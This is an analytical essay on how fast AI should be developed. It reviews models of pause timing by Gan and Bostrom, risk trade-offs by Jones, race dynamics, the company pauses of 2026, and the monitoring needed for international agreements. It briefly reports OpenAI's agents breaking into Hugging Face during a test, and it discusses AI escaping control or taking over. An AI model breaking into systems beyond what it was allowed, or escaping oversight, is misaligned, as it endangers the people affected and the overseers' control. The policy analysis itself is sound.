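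Gan finds that waiting to pause can be better than pausing immediately if stronger models make safety research much more productive and knowledge gained from early models becomes out of date. If productivity triples over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. Waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27% from the 30% left by an immediate pause. In the central case, by contrast, a pause that begins in the last month or so raises the risk.

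In this model, pausing too early is a smaller mistake than pausing too late. But the result may make late pauses look worse than they are, because it assumes that the company keeps running its most dangerous AI system throughout. If the company switched that system off and studied it under tight restrictions, it would face less state risk while it waited.

### Learning about an uncertain danger

Time can also be useful because people learn whether the danger is real. Imagine a technology with an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10 units, and a 20% chance of being harmful and costing 30. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Adopting it now gives an expected gain of

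0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If a year's delay reduced any later benefit or harm by a tenth but revealed whether the technology was safe, people would adopt it only if it was, and the expected gain would be 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the year revealed nothing, the delay would reduce the expected gain from 2 to 1.8. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises work by the economist Joshua Gans, therefore bases the case for a pause on learning about harms during it.

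Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology while still learning about its risks. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up over time. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. The published version adds the condition that the damage must be large. Their model covers the use of a technology across many industries, so it is more relevant to deployment than to the training of new models.

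In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider both development and deployment. They distinguish learning by doing, in which a company scales a technology up and sees what happens, from learning by waiting, in which side effects or research findings emerge with time. Learning by doing is risky because, in their model, nobody can scale the technology back down, but waiting delays the benefits.

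They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale the technology by each date and changes as evidence arrives. They assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to risk other people's safety. They prove that no tax or other rule guarantees society a better result when the regulator is unsure what the company knows or wants. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still have reason to follow later. The proof also holds when waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

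The guarantee can delay safe technology, because a company that privately learns its technology is safe still has to wait until the regulator has seen enough evidence. If the company instead learns that the technology is dangerous, it can stop below the limit. The guarantee also applies only to a case with one regulator, one company and no foreign rival.

Whether delaying AI lowers the chance of catastrophe depends largely on whether people learn about the most important dangers while they wait. Another year with today's models may reveal little about failures that appear only when an AI is strong enough to get away with them. If so, a regulator would have to learn mostly by letting companies take small steps and examining each new model closely, and each step would carry some transition risk.

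## How much risk is worth accepting to have the benefits sooner?

People who agree on all four questions, and on how much a delay would lower the risk, may still disagree about the pace because they give different weight to those who die during the delay. About 62 million people die each year, mostly from disease and old age. If a safe superintelligence could cure both, each year of waiting would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. If waiting prevents human extinction, it saves everyone alive at the time and allows many more people to be born.

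How much risk is worth accepting depends on whether people who do not exist yet count. On an impersonal view, a couple has a reason to have a child if the child would be happy. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, the child's happiness is not a reason, because no one misses out if the couple stay childless. This view leaves out almost everyone in the distant future, because the pace of AI affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so who is born.

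### Why counting future people favours safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the impersonal argument long before the present dispute. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them.

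Despite this apparently overwhelming argument for speed, Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, for example, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad, on average, as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing everything.

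The argument assumes that additional happy lives keep adding value, however many there are, and that a life in the far future counts about as much as one today. Bostrom thought the conclusion would still hold if these assumptions were only partly true. But he also saw that it would change on a person-affecting view, where the goal is to help only people who already exist. Someone with that view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive, and should therefore care more about speed.

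### Why existing people might accept a high risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what the person-affecting view implies. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, a common comparison, because everyone alive today will die anyway without some great advance in medicine.

His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that risk for life could expect another 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching gives people more years on average if

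(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x has to be below about 97%.

Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumed 1,400 years of life after a successful launch. If success raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Death is also the worst outcome in the model. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of servitude, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the limit would be about 49% by the same reasoning.

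### How long should existing people wait?

People can also launch later, once safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom asks which launch date gives people alive today the most years of life on average. For a launch after t years, that average is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance that a person is still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

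t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the continuous rate at which safety research lowers that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

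If the quantity in the square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, so r is 0.105. The best wait is

(1/0.105) × ln[0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243] = 9.4 years,

by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. If it fell by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately despite the even chance of extinction, because too many of them would die before waiting did much good. If it fell by 90% a year, they should wait about 1.7 years. Long waits make sense only when safety research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon. The table gives more of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

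| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

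Bostrom does not work through the case of a 10% risk that falls by a fifth each year, for which Binder's rule recommended a wait of 14 years. His formula gives

(1/0.223) × ln[0.1 × 0.248 / 0.0243] = 0.1 years,

or about one month. The two calculations agree about AI and differ in what people lose by waiting. Binder's rule counted a 0.1% yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. Bostrom counts a 2.5% yearly chance that a given person dies.

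The 2.5% is too high for this purpose. People have an average of 40 years left to live, but fewer than one in 40 die each year, because most are fairly young and will die decades from now. The 62 million annual deaths are only about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people. The choice between launching today and slightly later depends on how many people die in the meantime, so 0.8% is the better figure. With it, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about five years instead of one month. Existing people would still want to launch much sooner than they could under Binder's rule.

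### What makes people more or less patient

The results also depend on whether people value benefits less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years about 18. The extra life then justifies a risk of at most 44% when the choice is between now and never, compared with 97% without discounting. If life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, however, discounting can favour launching sooner, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life to begin.

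People may also be averse to risk. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom represents this with the formula

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where x is the discounted amount of good life a person gets and a higher γ means more caution. His main value for γ, 0.26, comes from studies of how people value additional years of life. With it, twice as much life is worth only 1.67 times as much, so a person would refuse the coin toss.

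The next table adds these changes one at a time for an initial risk of 50%.

| Assumptions | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% yearly discount | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Also, people are averse to risk | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The recommended wait changes by only a few years when safety research makes good progress. When there is little progress, the wait ranges from no time at all to almost three decades, depending on preferences people may never have thought about.

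An average also hides the fact that people would prefer different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low risk of death that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so she gains very little from launching a year earlier and should usually prefer to wait while safety research is still lowering the AI risk. But if that risk is 10% and falls by a fifth each year, then under the formula an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year should prefer to launch at once. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain than comfortable ones, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner.

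Bostrom considers the objection that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that the young should not risk their lives to extend life beyond that. He replies that people may tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, both of which a successful launch could relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health, so they evidently valued living longer, even in poor health.

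### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can deploy AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. Researchers can study only weaker systems before AGI is available, but during the pause they can examine it under restrictions and perhaps use it to help with their work. He therefore expects a "safety windfall", in which the risk falls very quickly at first and then more slowly as researchers run out of easier problems.

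In one scenario, AGI is available now, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for five years after that. The best pause lasts 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when the risk starts to fall more slowly, so the recommended lengths mostly reflect how long each period of faster decline was assumed to last. Following these recommendations would also mean accepting high risks, since a pause of 1.3 years lowers a 50% risk only to about 26%.

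If people can also choose the pace before AGI, it is often best to speed up so that they reach the windfall sooner. In a scenario where AGI would normally take five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best choice is to have AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Gan's model mostly favours an early pause because powerful AI is dangerous for as long as companies keep running it. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes only at launch, so researchers can study a finished AGI for years without losing control of it. That assumption is generous, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Bostrom also considers the possibility that AI just short of AGI makes the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading biological weapons. If the yearly death rate doubled once AGI was available, the pause should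 usually be shorter. But the possibility that the AI escapes during the pause is also a reason to reach AGI more slowly.

A medical advance could justify a much longer wait for AGI. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that other research would slow ageing by 90% within five years, they could postpone AGI for 50 years at a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years.

He also considers safety tests. People begin with no idea which of seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, is the true one, and run a new test each time research has lowered the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of whether the risk is 10% or 20%, but repeated failures do show that something is badly wrong. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch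 from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk slightly, because people launch early when the tests go well. Deciding in advance how to respond to the results is therefore better than fixing a launch date, provided that those in charge are willing to wait when a test fails.

Bostrom does not claim to have found the best pace overall. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to include an impersonal analysis but left it for later work, which he may never do. He also says the paper does not by itself support any policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

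### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones studied the same trade-off with more emphasis on income. In the basic model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of ending humanity. Society should keep using it until

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

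Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%. Then g/δ is 10, and society should continue until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a parameter, γ. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being when γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling when γ is higher.

| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
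|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. That is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The table is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions than of what the answer should be.

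When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth is worth only a modest risk. With γ at 2, in Jones's figures, a year of life today gives 6 units of well-being and a year with infinite consumption gives 7. A single gamble for infinite wealth is then worthwhile only if the risk of death is below 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Longer life can justify a larger risk, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who valued every year equally would accept a risk of death of up to 50% to double their remaining years, even with no increase in income. Jones likewise finds that large existential risks could be worth accepting if AI greatly reduced deaths from other causes.

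This explains much of the gap between the 2% risk an economist would accept and Bostrom's 97%. The economist and Bostrom may agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about whether it will mainly make people richer or let them live for centuries. Nobody has yet shown that AI can extend lives that much. Someone who doubts that it can should be much more cautious, even if they count only people alive today.

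### Does a longer life expectancy justify the gamble?

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse an operation and risks only her own life, but a company that launches superintelligence would also risk the lives of people who would have refused. A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom in effect lets a planner decide when to operate, whatever the patient wants. Bostrom answered that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that a longer average life expectancy is not enough to make a launch legitimate, particularly when 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds want different dates.

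The same reader pointed out that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to be happy, the world to continue and society to remain one they can understand. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because people who want to protect their grandchildren would wait longer, while those who want to save their parents would hurry. He adds that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He says only that people's wish for humanity to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis he set aside. But existing people have this wish, so an analysis limited to them should still give it some weight if it includes what they want as well as how they feel.

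Another commenter asked what this reasoning would have meant for earlier generations. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 70 years. On the simplest version of Bostrom's model, a generation with 40 years left should therefore have taken that chance, even with a 95% chance of extinction. Most people would find this appalling, most likely because they give some weight to future generations. Bostrom does not fully endorse the person-affecting view either, and suggested that it might be one part of a more complicated morality, like one party in a parliament.

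### Does caring about the far future favour delay?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter a great deal, often more than effects on the present. *Astronomical Waste* seems to commit longtermists to caution, but Matthew Barnett, who expects alignment to be fairly easy, thinks it does not.

He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, while an AI that did so would still exist and could build its own civilisation and even settle the stars. The eight billion deaths would be a terrible disaster, but intelligent life would continue. In his view, the choice then depends on how many existing people AI might kill and how many it might save. These stakes rise together, because an AI able to invent the technology to destroy humanity could probably also cure ageing.

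Barnett's objection overlooks part of Bostrom's argument. In 2003 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The risk of an AI civilisation filling the galaxy with something worthless fits this definition. Barnett replies that computers can probably have minds that matter morally. Even so, a conscious AI could create a much worse future than people would have.

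On an impersonal view, even a small difference in value between an AI civilisation and a human one would matter. If the AI civilisation were 90% as good, preventing a takeover would save a tenth of the future's value, and lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of about a million years. Barnett therefore has to show that the two futures would be almost equally good, or that nobody can tell which would be better.

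His stronger argument is about prediction. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, so he doubts that anyone can predict how the pace of AI will affect the next billion years. A delay might only postpone an AI takeover, and a longtermist has to show that it would permanently change the distant future. One answer is that the long-term effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict, because extinction is permanent. If a delay gave researchers time to solve the control problem and so prevented extinction, its effects would last. The disagreement therefore returns to how much safer researchers can make AI with extra time. Barnett thinks they can achieve little, because cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly through use.

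He would accept a one-year delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to lower it by one. Both judgments hold up if we count only people alive today. At today's rate, about 62 million people would die during the one-year delay, while lowering the risk by ten percentage points would save 800 million of the world's eight billion people on average. About 620 million would die during the ten-year delay, while lowering the risk by one point would save 80 million on average. This assumes that AI would otherwise have saved everyone who died during the delay, so it makes delay look as harmful as possible.

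On this count, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival and thinks other dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, a reduction of about 0.1 points is enough. People using either standard would support a year's delay that lowered the risk by two points and reject one that lowered it by 0.05. If the delay lowered the risk by 0.4 points, only those using the second standard would support it, even if everyone agreed on every fact about AI.

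## Can a slowdown work if rivals keep going?

A delay gives safety researchers more time only if dangerous AI arrives later. If one company stops and its rivals do not, the world may get the same system a few months later from a less careful company.

Suppose a company thinks that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that its rival's would have a 20% chance. If the rival is certain to carry on, the company doubles the risk by dropping out. Dropping out reduces the risk only if the rival is more likely than not to stop as well. People at the company might therefore work as fast as they can even if they wish everyone would slow down.

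### How a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Precautions take time, so each team has a reason to skimp on them.

Suppose two teams are racing to build advanced AI, and each values a safe win at 1, a safe win by its rival at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. The leader's head start lets it tie with its rival while keeping a chance of avoiding disaster that is 20 percentage points higher. If the leader is careful enough to have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, the rival can overtake it by accepting a chance just under 60%. Winning this way is worth almost 0.6 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So the rival cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

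The cutting stops when the leader reaches 40%. To win, the rival would now have to settle for just under 20%, which is worth no more than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. The leader wins the race, with a 60% chance of disaster. In this example,

leader's chance of avoiding disaster = head start / enmity = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%,

where enmity is how much worse a team finds its rival's safe win than its own. If enmity were only 0.25, the leader could afford a chance of 80%. It could also afford 80% if its head start were twice as large.

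*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information about rivals' progress increases it too, because a team that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. This complicates any agreement to slow down, since rivals have to watch each other to know that both are keeping it.

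### When is winning worth the risk?

The prize in this race is unusual because the winner may be unable to control it. Katja Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, points out that most people are on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. One reader replied that some people accept the danger and race anyway, because they think the future would be worse if an adversary built the AI.

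Carlsmith gives an example in which both could be right. If your country rushes to build superintelligence and its rival does not, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between what the two countries want.

The table shows what each choice is worth to you. A future led by your country counts as 1 and extinction as 0. A shared future is worth the average of a future led by your country and one led by your rival. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win.

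| Your choice | Rival's choice | Value if a rival-led future is half as good as yours | Value if a rival-led future is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Race | Holds back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hold back | Races | 0.20 | 0 |
| Race | Races | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If a country thinks a future led by its rival would be half as good as one it led itself, its best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both countries prefer to hold back, and each will do so if it trusts the other to do the same. If a rival-led future is worth nothing to either country, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better for each country whatever the other does, so trust alone will not get them to hold back, even though both would be better off if they did.

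A higher risk of losing control weakens the case for racing. If a country that rushed alone faced a 60% risk instead of 50%, rushing would be worth only 0.4. Even a country that saw no value in a rival-led future would then hold back if its rival did. But Carlsmith warns that a government that does not believe in the danger may race whatever others do.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. People who want the United States to race usually expect the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also be the worst kind to lose control of, and the very rapid progress that probably produced it would have left little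 time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge could use the AI to overthrow the democracy that the race was meant to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

This is a strong reply to people who expect a decisive advantage, but not to a government that wants only a modest lead. Danger alone also doesn't remove the temptation to build. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, it will build. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to less than 10% would give it reason to hold back.

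In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when two countries would each choose a moratorium out of self-interest. They find that both countries will pause if they consider a loss of control bad enough compared with losing the race. A pause is easier to sustain if the loser would still share in the benefits, and hardest when the countries are almost level, because a little corner-cutting could decide the winner. In some cases the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

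Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, which makes pausing look better than it is. They think the conditions for a moratorium are becoming more likely, partly because 64% of Americans in one poll opposed building superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But the governments that would have to agree to a moratorium may see the danger differently from their voters.

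### How long can a leader wait?

A slowdown could come from a single leader, a national law or an international agreement.

| Kind of slowdown | How long it can last | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader spends its lead | Until a rival catches up, probably within months | A real lead and a good idea of its size | A rival is closer than the leader thinks |
| A national moratorium | As long as voters support it and foreign rivals stay behind | Laws, inspectors and penalties | Development moves abroad or into the armed forces |
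| An international agreement | Perhaps a few years | Inspections that catch cheating in time to respond | A country cheats, or the enforcers abuse their power |

A leader that spends its lead needs nobody's permission, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. It may last longer than the lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower six months behind that needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. As it gets closer it has less left to copy, and it has to rely on its own slower research. In a simple version of the model,

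catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's speed from copying divided by its speed from its own research. If copying provides four-fifths of its progress, u is 4 and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. If copying provides half, u is 1 and the lead lasts about eight months. A follower that copies nothing catches up in six.

Nobody has measured how much real followers copy. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's figure of 12 months and worked backwards to estimate that copying provides 81% of the follower's early progress. The calculation shows why a lead could last longer than it looks, but it doesn't show that the American lead over China would last a year.

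The value of the pause also depends on what happens after one country wins. Gan's scenario is a race between two countries. If the first to finish somehow also ends the danger from the other's AI, the risk of catastrophe is 80% at full speed and 29% if the leader spends 12 months on safety research. If the follower carries on and finishes its own system, the risk is 99% without the pause and 94% with it, because the pause makes the leader's AI much safer but leaves its rival's almost as dangerous as before.

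Some domestic rules even backfire. In the same scenario, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader near the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives an unrestrained follower time to catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader uses only 5% of its computing power to improve its models and 25% for safety, the global risk falls to 41%.

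### The company pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 were short. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August and the training of its most powerful models in September. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays despite having close rivals, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. A company with a two-month lead can delay for six weeks and stay ahead, but it would probably lose that lead if it delayed for six months.

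The two delays are much weaker evidence that rivals will follow a company that stops. Anthropic's delay came about two months after OpenAI's, but OpenAI was dealing with a failure in its own systems, which would have given it a reason to stop even without competitors. A better test would be whether rivals followed a company that, for the sake of a general slowdown, gave up a model it believed it could safely build. Anthropic could also keep improving its methods while it delayed pretraining, so it gave up less than it would have in a full halt.

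### What can one country do by itself?

A government can solve part of the problem that companies cannot by holding every American company to the same standard, so that none loses customers to an American rival by being careful. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this approach. Aviation regulators approve aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could require a company to show that its next system is safe before training it. Governments already ban some research, such as work on biological weapons.

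National rules do less about foreign rivals, and strict ones could help those rivals because researchers might move to countries with weaker rules. A moratorium with a national security exception could shift AI from companies to the armed forces, where it would receive less public scrutiny and be more likely to be used for destruction. Officials could also demand so much paperwork that safety teams would have less time for their work.

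If a government stops AI development before dangerous systems are close, voters may see only the lost jobs and medicines and refuse to support a later pause that would do more good. A failed campaign for a pause can have a similar effect, because people may stop listening to warnings if no disaster follows. If a moratorium does pass, it could last too long. Officials would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for a cure, so they may keep extending it.

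### What builds up during a pause?

An overhang builds up during a pause in training because factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. In Gan's model, a company has four times as much computing power after a year's pause, but this only doubles the speed of its research because some of the extra power is wasted. After a two-year pause, it has 16 times as much computing power and does research four times as fast.

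This later burst could be more dangerous than steady progress. People would have less time with each intermediate system, so they would miss faults that slower progress might have revealed. Hospitals, courts and armies would have to adapt to several years of change at once. After a very long pause, ordinary computers might be powerful enough to run dangerous models, and governments would find it much harder to track everyone who could run them.

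The overhang may be smaller than this suggests. Companies buy chips partly because they expect to sell better AI, so they may buy fewer during a pause. Gan leaves this effect out. Carlsmith likewise expects new methods to come more slowly if fewer people work on AI and they have less computing power for experiments.

Even a large overhang is worth accepting if people use the pause well. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. If working twice as fast after the pause also makes each step twice as dangerous, the danger is still only 2 × 0.36 = 72% of the original. If the research had cut the danger only to 60%, the same doubling would raise it to 120%, and the pause would have made things worse.

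Governments can also keep some limits in place when the pause ends, so that a company with a year's worth of unused chips can't switch them all on at once.

### How long can an agreement last?

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, so the pause can in principle last longer. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month pause by both lowers the global risk to 7%, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. But each country still has a reason to cheat, and the growth in computing power that creates an overhang also makes cheating faster.

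At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After a year of honest pausing it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The time shrinks because the follower has more computers to work with, even though its models have not improved. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to discover a secret programme and respond.

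To find out when an agreement stops being worthwhile, Gan assigns values to the possible outcomes.

- Both countries pause: 2.5 for each.
- Both race: 1 for each.
- One cheats and gets away with it: 3.2 for the cheat and 0.6 for the other.

If the honest country catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance p of being caught in time satisfies

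p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means p must be at least 32%. Inspectors do not have to be nearly certain of finding a secret programme, because a country that they catch loses a great deal. But this level of monitoring only makes cheating a bad bet. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

Each country gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from the agreement, so it will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The necessary monitoring costs more as the time to respond shrinks.

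| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the agreement still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement can last about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last almost 32 months, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the countries will not sign. If the honest country needs two months to respond by restarting its programme, the limit falls from 19 months to 11. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can confirm it, the limit rises to about 25 months because the agreement is worth more to each of them.

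More evenly matched countries have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even without copying anything. These two countries could never reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could if it were halved.

The values are invented, so 19 months is not a forecast. Gan also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In his scenario, a leader that waited out the three-year pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final level of AI first. Being overtaken therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for example because the follower could use it to win a war.

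Gan also finds that greater danger can make it harder for rivals to cooperate. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a country honoring the agreement would rather let its rival cheat than restart the race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. By about month 10, the necessary monitoring costs too much, so on these figures an agreement can work for only about four months. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which would require far cheaper monitoring, or far slower growth in computing power, than Gan assumes.

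### What would inspectors have to see?

Inspectors would have to find cheating early enough for the other country to respond. If they took ten months to discover a secret programme, they would be in time at the start of Gan's pause but too late a year into it. A long agreement therefore needs either inspections that improve over time or an earlier restart date.

Chips are the easiest thing to check. The most advanced ones depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, and large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and examine the data centres' training records.

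Better methods are much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's paused systems in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He therefore thinks that controls on chips could hold for at least a few years but might not last for decades. He also notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international ban that lacked effective verification.

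Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary civilian AI. According to research they draw on, arms control is rare because each country has to show that it is complying without giving away military secrets. This is easiest when the banned technology is distinctive and the economy does not depend on it. They accept that AI in general meets neither condition. Superintelligence may not be distinctive either, if companies build it by gradually improving the models they sell to customers.

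If the agreement allowed new systems that were shown to be safe, inspectors might have to learn how an American system works to judge it, and some of them could pass that knowledge to China. The American government could avoid this risk by agreeing to a complete halt instead, but it would then give up safe and useful new systems.

### The case for building the brakes first

Carlsmith argues that people should build the ability to stop AI development in case they find strong evidence that they need to. He does not claim that the world should stop now. Without that ability, people would be accepting extinction in any realistic scenario where humanity can survive only by slowing down.

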